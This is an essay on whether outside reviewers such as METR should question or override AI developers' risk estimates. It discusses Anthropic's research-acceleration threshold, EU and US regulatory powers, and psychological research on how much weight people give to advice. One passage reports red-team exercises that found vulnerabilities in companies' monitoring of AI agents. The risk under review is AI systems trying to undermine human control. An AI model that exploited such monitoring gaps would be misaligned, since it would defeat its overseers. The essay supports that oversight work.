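An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves unclear whether the true figure has passed 2. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that it has is close to 50%. Someone would have to decide in advance whether the threshold applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range.

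METR's estimate also differs in scope from Anthropic's August statement, which concerned only the speed-up from AI. METR's figure covers every cause, including new staff. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If overall progress had doubled, AI's own contribution would then be a factor of about 1.7 if the causes multiply, or 1.8 if they add. METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement could therefore both be right. But Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so the company could cross it even if AI's own contribution stayed below a factor of two.

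METR's staff did not all agree, though most of those who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of about two. Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

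Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it was looking for. Mowshowitz also notes that the public models alone fit a pattern of progress jumping once and then continuing at its old pace. That pattern no longer fits once the unreleased models are included, which a reviewer with only published documents could not have learned. Still, Anthropic's own publications already showed signs of acceleration, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 in one model's documentation and about 1.7 in another's.

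#### Access and redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information from both documents. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended on the hidden material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Seeing that material might therefore not settle the question for readers, but without it they have to rely on METR's reading.

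The terms of access changed while METR was working. On October 14, METR set out its approach to risk assessment, including its approach to transparency about redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish information that would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team's six members have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

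Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked under older terms, which gave them only Anthropic's internal report and let the company veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but it removed most of the key evidence from the assessment that drew on far better access, since reviewers who see more confidential material have more to leave out.

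#### Anthropic's statement of November 10

Anthropic first addressed the threshold in a securities filing earlier in the week of METR's two publications. Cotra notes that the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, she concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This reason fits the policy because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress.

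Anthropic's stated judgment moved toward METR's, but these dates don't show that METR caused the change. Anthropic had the underlying data all along, and to redact METR's findings, it must have seen them before publication. It may have responded to METR or to its own forecasts. Companies that plan to sell shares to the public also have legal reasons to disclose risks early.

### Whether outsiders should produce the evidence

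Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that for the risk of humans losing control of AI, outside investigations like METR's are needed more than checks on developers' existing claims. She says companies' claims about this risk are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm every claim a company makes and still know little about the danger. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them, and she wants companies to publish far more evidence.

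She also wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other companies can copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists can contribute. These scientists would also suffer from a catastrophe, but they gain less from rapid progress than company employees do. Public evidence also makes it easier to tell whether an evaluator is rigorous or just friendly to the company.

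Cotra's employer carries out such investigations, so she has a stake in the argument, although she writes in a personal capacity. Her premise about vague claims is well supported. Google DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined in its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to rate gpt-oss-120b as highly capable.

Vagueness is a weaker objection to questioning a developer than to simply checking its claims, though, because reviewers can ask the developer to make a vague claim precise, as METR did with its checklist in 2025. Anthropic's August statement also contained a number, and METR found the problem with it by looking at the company's private figures. The independent estimate of 1.9 was close to the 1.97 that METR had calculated from those figures. The separate assessment mainly added a range, a longer run of data and a view on the causes.

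Outsiders can also produce evidence that the developer doesn't have, which is the best support for Cotra's argument. METR's *Updates* describe an exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI in 2026, also with new findings. Questions about a written risk case probably wouldn't have exposed these weaknesses, because the companies presumably didn't know about them.

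The November assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard for publishing evidence. She had warned in September that if evaluators examined a company and reported only a high-level judgment, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had done a good job. METR published much more than a high-level judgment, but left out most of what had persuaded it. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. For a report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, METR published its methodology but not its prompts or code.

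Outside reviewers can do all of this without their conclusions binding the developer. Cotra expects companies to manage their own safety practices for now, but thinks durable safety will probably need shared technical standards enforced across the industry.

### What makes a judgment binding

METR's estimate did not oblige anyone to do anything. For such a judgment to be binding, a law or contract would have to give it legal effect. The law or contract would also have to specify what action follows from an estimate, including when its range falls on both sides of the threshold. It would have to give the reviewer a right to evidence, because a company has little reason to volunteer data to someone who may use it to stop a launch. It would also need to include a penalty for ignoring the decision and a way to appeal it.

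A government can be able to obtain a developer's evidence without being able to overrule its decision. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see what the company had redacted, but they would still need a law to make the company act on that information.

The European Commission comes closest to having all these powers. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), it supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. Its enforcement powers over them began on August 2, 2026, under the Act's timetable. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risk" themselves, but the Commission can also form its own view. It can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code (Article 92).

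If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

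The Commission can override a provider in the strict sense, because its evaluation can prevail over the provider's. But it may first question the provider in a "structured dialogue", and it can make safeguards the provider offers legally binding. It does not approve models before release. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market, and its recitals exclude some purely internal uses. So it may not cover a model that an American company uses only to speed up its own research, which was the main concern in the Anthropic episode.

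In the United States, comparable federal powers are still proposals. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major bills, none of which was law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Form | Main differences |
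|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

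Whether officials can block a model's release or must approve it affects who has to make the case. To block a release, officials would presumably need grounds for calling the model dangerous, which pushes them to form their own judgment. If their approval is required, the developer must satisfy them before releasing the model, so they don't need their own risk estimate. The MONITOR Act could therefore work mainly through questioning, even though it looks like the more forceful proposal.

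The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would require the kind of measurement METR attempted in November. Officials who tried to enforce a limit of twice the old rate would have had an estimate of 1.9 times that rate, with a range that depended heavily on the assumptions. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If progress continued at twice its old pace, those 18 months would equal three years of progress at the earlier rate.

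### The case for overriding

One argument for letting reviewers override a developer's risk judgment is that the developer gains from a launch but would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. This argument doesn't require reviewers to be cleverer than developers.

Suppose that releasing a model is worth $1 billion to its developer and another $2 billion to everyone else. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. If it cares only about money, it will release the model whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 10%. For society, the release is worthwhile only below 3%. At a probability of 5%, the developer could have an accurate estimate, answer every question honestly and still make the wrong choice for everyone else, because questions that correct its beliefs don't change its financial incentives.

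A developer's interests can influence its risk estimate, even though it may care about much more than money and Anthropic opened itself to METR's review voluntarily. Anthropic expressed doubt in its private August report but left it out of the public version. That may have been ordinary simplification, but a company that wanted to avoid alarm would make the same edit.

When a developer puts the risk at 2% and a reviewer puts it at 10%, the possibility of irreversible harm is another reason to act on the higher figure until they know more. If a reviewer wrongly holds back a model, people lose its benefits for some months, but the developer can release it later. No one can undo a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, or recall every copy of a model that anyone was free to download.

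Questioning also takes time, as does independent assessment. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to reach its own estimate. At twice the old pace, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months. A developer can keep building during either process unless someone has the power to make it wait. In urgent cases, a temporary power to pause development may be more useful than a power to replace the developer's risk estimate with the reviewer's own.

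Conflicts of interest are a stronger reason for outsiders to control the decision than for them to replace the developer's estimate. In the example above, a regulator could accept the developer's figure of 5% and still refuse permission because that risk is too high for everyone else. Outsiders need to replace the estimate only if it is wrong and questions fail to correct it, or if there is no time to ask them.

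A reviewer with binding power could also be wrong. Even METR, which had unusually good access, produced estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. A regulator who expects blame for a disaster but not for a lost benefit may block too much. Delays can do lasting damage too, for example if a patient dies waiting for a treatment that a blocked model would have helped find.

Letting outside reviewers override Anthropic's risk judgments would probably have made little difference in 2026. METR published its estimate only five days before the company said it had met the threshold, and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Under Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, the finding would have called for a stronger safety argument, not necessarily a halt. The power to override would matter more at a company that disputed the estimate or had never given METR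 access.

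## How much weight people give to another's estimate

A reviewer that can't override a developer's risk estimate can still share its own and hope the developer revises. Psychologists have measured how far people move their estimates after seeing someone else's, mostly by asking students to estimate things like dates and distances. On average, people move a bit more than a third of the way toward the other person's estimate. Reactions vary widely, though, and moving further doesn't always make an estimate better.

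### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, one person (the judge) estimates a quantity, sees another person's (the advisor's) estimate, and then gives a final answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 undergraduates guess the dates of 15 historical events. The students then went through the questions again, this time seeing their first answer next to another student's, which the computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50. They could use this advice or ignore it. They never saw the correct dates, and they earned about 30 cents for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

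Experimenters summarize each revision as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, one who adopts it gives it 1, and one who moves halfway gives it 0.5. In Yaniv's sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the advisor says 1830. If the student settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27. That was also the average weight in the experiment, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The canal opened in 1869, so this student would have been more accurate moving halfway.

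Psychologists call this egocentric discounting: people give another's estimate less weight than accuracy would warrant.

In the running example, where the developer estimates 2% and the reviewer 10%, a weight of 0.39 on the reviewer's estimate moves the developer to 5.1%, just past the 5% threshold at which it has to act. A weight of 0.30 moves it only to 4.4%. The developer reaches the threshold at a weight of 0.375, which is uncomfortably close to what experimenters usually find. If the developer thinks about risk in ratios, however, a weight of 0.39 moves it only to 3.7%, and it would need a weight of about 0.57 to reach 5%.

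Yaniv also found that students gave less weight to advice that was further from their own answer. Someone who thinks a town is 10 miles away may adjust a little on hearing 15, but on hearing 80 will suspect that one of them has made a mistake. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) reports that in several later experiments, people gave the most weight to advice at a middle distance. A reviewer might still gain by exaggerating. If it announced 40% and the developer gave that estimate a weight of only 0.15, the developer would move to 7.7%, further than an honest 10% would probably take it. The reviewer would presumably lose influence later, once the developer stopped believing its numbers.

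### What the average shows

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites an older review that put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3 and a newer meta-analysis, by Bailey and colleagues (2023), that put it at 0.39. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 effects from experiments with 17,296 people. Their 95% interval for the average is narrow, at 0.37 to 0.42, but results varied widely between experiments. The variances they report imply that the average weight under a particular set of experimental conditions could easily fall between about 0.07 and 0.71. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how much weight one developer will give one review.

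What judges believed about the advisor was the best predictor of the weight they gave. The table applies the averages to the running example.

| What the judge knew or had to estimate | Average weight | Developer's 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor described as low quality | 0.32 | 4.6% |
| Advisor described in neutral terms | 0.37 | Just under 5% |
| Advisor described as high quality | 0.48 | 5.8% |
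| Neutral advisor, quantity with a definite answer | 0.35 | 4.8% |
| Neutral advisor, uncertain or subjective quantity | 0.55 | 6.4% |

People gave advice from an advisor they knew nothing special about only slightly more weight than advice from one they had reason to think was poor. A reviewer with no reputation may therefore get little more attention than one with a bad reputation. Bailey and colleagues could not say much about whether people recognize good advice, because they could code the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of the effects.

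The last row of the table may be the most relevant to AI risk, because estimating the chance that a model will sabotage its developer is more like forecasting a stock than guessing the number of coins in a jar. But that row also includes matters of opinion, such as ratings of services, where people may defer because they think there is no right answer to defend. A developer probably doesn't see its risk estimate as a matter of opinion.

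The pattern of results also suggested that some studies with low weights were never published, so the true average is probably below 0.39. When Bailey and colleagues corrected for the missing studies, the average for high-quality advisors fell to 0.41, although a second test found no clear publication bias in that group. The usual scoring also makes people look more receptive than they are, because it counts a move away from the advice as a weight of 0. A developer that lowered its estimate to 1% in response to a critical review would get the same score as one that ignored the review.

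Bailey and colleagues found no difference between advice that judges had chosen to receive and advice that experimenters imposed on them. Judges saw the "imposed" advice without asking for it but remained free to ignore it, so the finding doesn't bear directly on overriding. Fewer than 5% of the studies examined optional advice, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Kämmer and colleagues mention other research suggesting that people are reluctant to use advice they didn't ask for.

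### Why the mean misleads

Few people move 39% of the way. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, point out that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. According to Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, people in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate nearly half the time and averaged the two about 20% of the time. When people choose, they usually choose their own estimate. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that people in several laboratory studies rejected the advice completely 25% to 60% of the time and adopted it completely only 2% to 13% of the time.

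Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe advice-taking with a two-stage "dual-hurdle" model. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. The model can separate effects that are mixed together in the average weight people give to advice. In one data set they reanalyzed, people had given more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans. The model showed that this was because more people adopted the algorithm's answer outright. Those who compromised did not move further toward the algorithm's advice than toward human advice.

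In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues have since applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised most often and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full, but responses varied widely across studies and individuals. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

The difference matters when a threshold is involved. Suppose 100 developers each estimate a risk at 2% and then see a reviewer's estimate of 10%. If 41 ignore it, 40 move halfway to it and 19 adopt it, the average weight they give it is 0.39. That weight would produce an estimate of 5.1%, but no developer ends up there. The 41 stay at 2% and do nothing, while the other 59 move to 6% or 10% and have to act. If instead 50 ignore it, 40 move halfway and 10 adopt it, the average weight falls to 0.30. A developer who gave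 the reviewer's estimate that weight would stay below the threshold, yet half of the 100 still cross it.

A reviewer would also want to know which of these reactions the developer had. A developer that moves from 2% to 4% has at least considered the reviewer's figure and may move again given better evidence. One that stays at 2% may have rejected the reviewer's reasoning or never considered it, and the reviewer can't tell which from the number alone.

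### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but usually can't see the advisor's. Yaniv also found that more knowledgeable students discounted advice more, which fits this explanation because they presumably had more reasons to recall. If Yaniv is right, a reviewer that explains its 10% estimate should shift a developer's estimate further than one that only states the number.

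People may also discount advice because they underestimate how much averaging helps, but that can't fully explain it. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) compared people who combined two other people's estimates with people who revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's. Both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy. People averaged when both estimates came from others, but often ignored the advice when one of the estimates was their own. Soll and Mannes also tested Yaniv's explanation against the idea that people overrate their own ability, and found that neither adequately accounted for the results.

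Kämmer and colleagues list several more possible reasons people give advice too little weight. People may anchor on the first number they think of and adjust it too little when they get new information. They may expect to feel more regret if they change their estimate and the advice turns out to be bad. They may also fear that changing their mind will make them look incompetent. That fear seems especially relevant to a company that has already published its estimate.

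Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, by Jaquiery, argues that laboratory experiments are unusually safe, whereas people elsewhere have to guard against advisors who want to mislead them. Jaquiery tested this with two advisors who generated their advice in the same way. Participants heard that one would always try to help and that the other might sometimes mislead them. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. Only 15 people contributed to that comparison, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

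The remedy depends on which of these explanations applies. If developers discount a review because they can't see its reasoning, the reviewer should publish more of it. If they suspect the reviewer's motives, publishing more may not help, and the reviewer should address its conflicts of interest instead. Several of these causes probably operate at once, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

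People also discount advice less in some tasks. Kämmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between options instead of estimating a number, and often followed the advice. A developer deciding whether to launch is also choosing between options, so a reviewer might have more influence by recommending a delay than by supplying a probability. Questions are arguably advice too, but they give the developer no number to move toward, so researchers can't measure their effect in the same way.

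### How much weight would be best

We can't say that a weight of 0.39 is too low without knowing the right weight. If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and make independent errors, the right weight is 0.5. A developer and its reviewer may differ in accuracy and share some mistakes, so we need a more general formula.

Let D be the developer's mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between its estimates and the truth over many similar cases. Let R be the same quantity for the reviewer. Let C be the average of the developer's error multiplied by the reviewer's error, which is positive if the two tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the developer gives the reviewer a weight of w, the error of the blended estimate is (1 − w) times the developer's error plus w times the reviewer's. Squaring this and taking the average gives the blend's mean squared error:

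(1 − w)²D + w²R + 2w(1 − w)C

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, differentiate with respect to w and set the result to zero. This gives w(D + R − 2C) = D − C, so the best weight is:

w = (D − C) / (D + R − 2C)

Bednarik and Schultze derive the special case in which the judge and the advisor are both unbiased and their errors are independent, so C is 0. In their example, the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, so the advisor should get a weight of 0.75.

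Suppose first that the developer is more accurate than the reviewer, with D = 4, R = 9 and C = 1, in squared percentage points. The best weight for the developer to give the reviewer's estimate is 3/11, or 0.27. The developer should move from 2% to only 4.2%, which is still below its threshold. So a developer that discounts a reviewer's estimate may be right to do so.

Now suppose the developer also puts the risk three percentage points too low on average. This bias adds 3² = 9 to the developer's mean squared error, so D becomes 13. If the reviewer has no bias, C is still 1. The best weight rises to 12/20, or 0.6, and the developer should move its estimate to 6.8%. The table compares different weights in the two cases.

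| Weight on the reviewer | Mean squared error, unbiased developer | Mean squared error, biased developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (developer ignores the reviewer) | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.27 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.39 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 1 (reviewer's estimate replaces the developer's) | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Replacing a biased developer's estimate with the reviewer's reduces the error from 13 to 9. But the best blend of the two reduces it to 5.8, because even a biased developer knows things the reviewer doesn't. This counts against overriding only if the reviewer discards the developer's estimate. A regulator with the final decision could blend the two estimates itself.

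Removing the bias would help even more. If the reviewer's questions led the developer to find and correct its three-point error, D would return to 4, and the best blend would have an error of only 3.2. Blending in another estimate reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. This gain depends on questions actually producing such corrections, and we can't determine from the formula whether they do.

The table also suggests that ordinary discounting does less harm than its name implies. A weight of 0.39 is close to the best possible in the first case and much better than nothing in the second. More accuracy is lost when people ignore advice entirely. In the standard case of two equally accurate people with independent errors, mean squared error would fall by 48% if every judge gave the advice a weight of 0.39, compared with 50% under equal weighting. The 100 developers in the earlier example had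 the same average weight, but 41 ignored the advice, 40 split the difference and 19 adopted it. Their mean squared error would fall by only 20%, because adopting someone else's estimate is no more accurate in this case than keeping your own.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second estimate, sometimes to nothing. With D = 4 and R = 9, raising C from 1 to 4 lowers the best weight on the second estimate to zero. At that point the correlation between the two sides' errors is about two-thirds, which seems plausible for a reviewer that works mostly from the developer's data. METR's November estimate of research speed at Anthropic relied heavily on the company's benchmark scores, so a fault in those scores would have misled both organizations. Replacing the developer's estimate entirely is best only if C is at least as large as R, which roughly means that the developer makes the reviewer's mistakes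 and adds more of its own.

Nobody knows D, R or C for estimates of AI catastrophe, because neither developers nor reviewers have a track record of such estimates to check. The developer therefore has to guess who is more accurate, and may overrate itself. Bednarik and Schultze model a judge who overrates their own relative accuracy by a factor of three. If the two sides are equally accurate, this judge gives the advice a weight of 0.25 and cuts the mean squared error by 37.5%, whereas averaging would cut it by 50%. But they also find that imperfect weighting beats simple averaging over a sizable range of conditions, mainly when one side is much more accurate.

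The formula also treats an estimate three points too high and one three points too low as equally bad. Since a catastrophe can't be undone, a developer might have good reason to act on a higher figure than the one that minimizes expected error.

### Groups, power and high stakes

Researchers have separately studied a few of the many ways companies differ from students. One is that a company's risk estimate is usually made by a group. Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, asked 252 people (Association for Psychological Science, *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*) to estimate percentages, such as the share of households that own pets, alone or in pairs. Pairs gave outside estimates a weight of about 0.20, and individuals gave them 0.32. In the running example, pairs would end at 3.6% and individuals at 4.6%. Pairs were more confident in their own estimates but no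 better at judging whose estimate was closer to the truth. Their final answers would have been significantly more accurate if they had given outside estimates as much weight as individuals did.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013) objected that a pair should give an outsider's estimate less weight than an individual should, a third rather than half, because the pair's own estimate already combines two opinions. By those standards, pairs and individuals gave outside estimates too little weight by similar amounts. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the members of each pair had talked before either committed to a number, so their estimate didn't really combine two independent opinions. The pairs' first estimates were less accurate than the average of two people who had worked separately. Minson and Mueller calculated that the pairs should have given an individual's estimate a weight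 of about 0.53, rather than a third.

Schultze and colleagues tried to settle the matter in 2019 with three experiments on 799 students. Pairs consistently gave advice roughly two-thirds of the weight that individuals gave it, which would be right if each pair held two independent opinions. But pairs did this whether or not they had been more accurate than individuals. Across the experiments, pairs whose members wrote down separate estimates before talking were more accurate than pairs who began by talking, yet both kinds gave roughly the same weight to advice. People seem to assume that pairs judge better than individuals without checking whether this is true in their case.

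A developer could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale. Twenty employees may sign off on an estimate of 2%, but if they all read the same draft and relied on the same tests, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 20 independent estimates. Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) tested whether groups discount advice more once they have reached a consensus, and Kämmer and colleagues suggest that consensus may strengthen a group's first opinion. An outside reviewer usually sees a risk report after the company has agreed on it internally, when the company may be least receptive to a different estimate.

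The reviewer may also be a group. Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain that if advice is the average of four independent people's estimates, a judge who counts everyone equally should give it a weight of 0.8. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes (2009) found that people rely more on groups than on individuals but don't increase the weight enough as the group grows. The members of a review team that works together for months aren't independent, so the team's size is a poor guide to how much weight its estimate deserves.

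Power seems to make people listen less. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In one, a survey of working professionals, those who rated themselves as more powerful took less advice, according to their coworkers. The researchers traced the effect to greater confidence and found no support for two other explanations, mood and failure to take another person's perspective. Tost and colleagues (2012) argue that powerful people discount even expert advice. According to Kämmer and colleagues, a later study reproduced the effect only when people had turned the advice down and then received it anyway.

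This evidence is relevant because developers hold most of the power in current reviews. Anthropic, for example, could decline METR's requests for information and redact its findings. If power makes people discount others' estimates, such a developer should revise its own estimate less than the average student. Unwelcome reviews would then have the least effect, even though the companies that don't invite reviewers may need them most. But the experimenters studied a person's sense of power, and a company's control over a reviewer's access may affect its staff differently.

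High stakes might make people either more careful or more stubborn. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied 49 contestants on a Norwegian television game show who estimated quantities such as how many meters a cow walks in 24 hours. A contestant won a round by coming closer to the truth than the average estimate of viewers playing at home, and could win up to about $10,000 in total. Three times per show, the contestant could ask for another estimate from family or friends, celebrities in the studio, or viewers in their hometown.

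The contestants gave this advice an average weight of 0.58, so they trusted it slightly more than their own estimates. They adopted it completely 22% of the time and rejected it completely 12% of the time. In the running example, a weight of 0.58 would move the developer's estimate to 6.6%. The contestants hardly benefited from the advice, though, because in about 80% of cases they and the advisor were wrong in the same direction, so averaging could cancel out very little of the error. As the formula predicts, advice helps little when it shares the judge's errors, whatever weight it gets.

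It is unclear why contestants gave the advice so much weight. In the final round, that weight had no detectable relationship with the money at stake, although there were too few contestants to rule out a moderate effect. Other features of the show may have mattered more. The tasks were strange and hard, the contestants had asked for the advice, and some would have had to reject their own family's answer on national television. The hometown figure also combined many people's guesses, so it deserved more weight than a single stranger's guess.

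A study of doctors is closer to risk assessment because it asked professionals to estimate probabilities. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe how Pálfi and colleagues (2022) asked general practitioners to estimate the chance that a patient had cancer, then showed them an estimate from a validated algorithm. The doctors gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.54. However, the patients were fictional, and an AI developer has no validated source of estimates for AI catastrophe to defer to.

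Research inside real organizations rarely measures how much weight people give to advice. Kämmer and colleagues classed 22 of the 143 studies they reviewed as organizational research. These mostly examined when and from whom managers seek advice, because it is hard to measure how much of the advice a company uses. Some found that companies did better when their chief executives sought more advice, but executives who choose their own advisors are in a different position from a developer facing an outside critic.

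None of these studies tests what happens when the judge would profit from one answer, or when the advisor can impose its answer. The students, contestants and doctors had no reason to prefer a low number to a high one, and the contestants had a strong reason to want the truth. A developer that wants to launch has a reason to prefer a low number, and it knows its own threshold. It could raise its estimate from 2% to 4.9%, staying under that threshold, credit the reviewer for the change and release the model on schedule. Its weight of advice would be 0.36, which in these experiments would look like an ordinary willingness to take advice.

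## Whether questions lead people to correct themselves

A reviewer who asks how the developer arrived at 2% gives it no rival number to discount, or to stop just short of. The hope is that the developer will find its own mistake. This ownership argument for questioning has three premises:

1. A question makes people search their own reasoning, and the search turns up real errors.
2. People trust what they find because it is theirs.
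3. A correction they made themselves therefore lasts, and they apply it to the next case.

Anthropic's correction after METR asked about training pressure fits the first premise, but one case can't show how often this happens. Psychologists have tested parts of the argument separately, often on people recruited online for small payments, and have found uneven support.

The studies also measured different outcomes: which kind of help people preferred, whether people changed their beliefs, or whether their beliefs became more accurate. Only a gain in accuracy shows that questions led people to correct themselves.

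### Three kinds of question

Reviewers can put very different things in the form of a question.

| Kind | Example | What the wording gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Real question | "Which routes to harm did you consider?" | The topic, and little else |
| Leading question | "Isn't 2% rather low for a model this capable?" | The answer the reviewer wants |
| Objection phrased as a question | "If nine of your eleven tests measure the same ability, why count them as eleven?" | The flaw the reviewer thinks it has found |

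Only a real question leaves the developer to search for errors in its own judgment. A leading question is closer to advice, because the developer can tell that the reviewer's risk estimate is higher and may discount it as people discount other advice. An objection phrased as a question may be more useful than either, but the reviewer has already found the possible error, and the developer only has to check it.

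Context can make these differences less clear. METR's question about training pressure was genuine, but by asking for more detail on that answer, METR also told Anthropic where it had doubts.

### Whether people find their own errors

In *Considering the opposite*, an early test of the first premise, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) prompted people to think about possibilities that conflicted with their beliefs. The 150 participants in the two experiments either judged new evidence on a social issue or tested an impression of someone's personality. In the first experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favored the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased. A reviewer could similarly ask a developer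 whether it would have trusted these eleven tests if the model had passed them.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that the method also works on experts. The experts estimated a value after seeing an "anchor", a number that tends to pull later estimates toward it, and the anchor had less effect on those who first listed arguments against it. But someone else had supplied that number. If a reviewer announces 10% and the developer lists reasons why 10% might be wrong, the developer will probably end up closer to its original 2%. The reviewer needs to ask why the developer's own number might be wrong.

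The benefits aren't always large. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people who had seen a high anchor rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average if they considered the opposite and 6.21 if they didn't. Their average estimates of the chance that they would use the supplier again were 68% and 74%, respectively. Their ratings of its service hardly differed. The differences in cost ratings and chance of reuse are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect will go in the predicted direction.

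People who consider the opposite may also change their answers without finding errors. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways this could happen. People may split the difference between their first answer and the alternative, or they may feel less certain and move toward the middle. Either would raise an estimate of 2%, whether or not it was too low.

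Questions improve accuracy only if they fix more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Suppose a share p of a developer's answers are wrong. If questions fix a share c of those and spoil a share s of the right ones, the share of right answers changes by:

pc − (1 − p)s

If 20% of a developer's answers are wrong, and questioning leads it to correct 30% of those but also to change 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. A careful developer starts with more right answers that it could change, so vague pressure to reconsider could easily make its risk case worse.

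Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, found that people asked to explain their answers mostly justified what they already thought. The 174 participants gave quick answers to five logic problems, then wrote an argument for each answer and could change it. On the problem the researchers analyzed most closely, 23 people changed their answer and 141 kept it. Those who had been wrong were hardly more likely to change (17%) than those who had been right (13%), and some of them switched to another wrong answer. The share of right answers on this problem fell from 63% to 57%, although the average score over all five stayed at 2.9.

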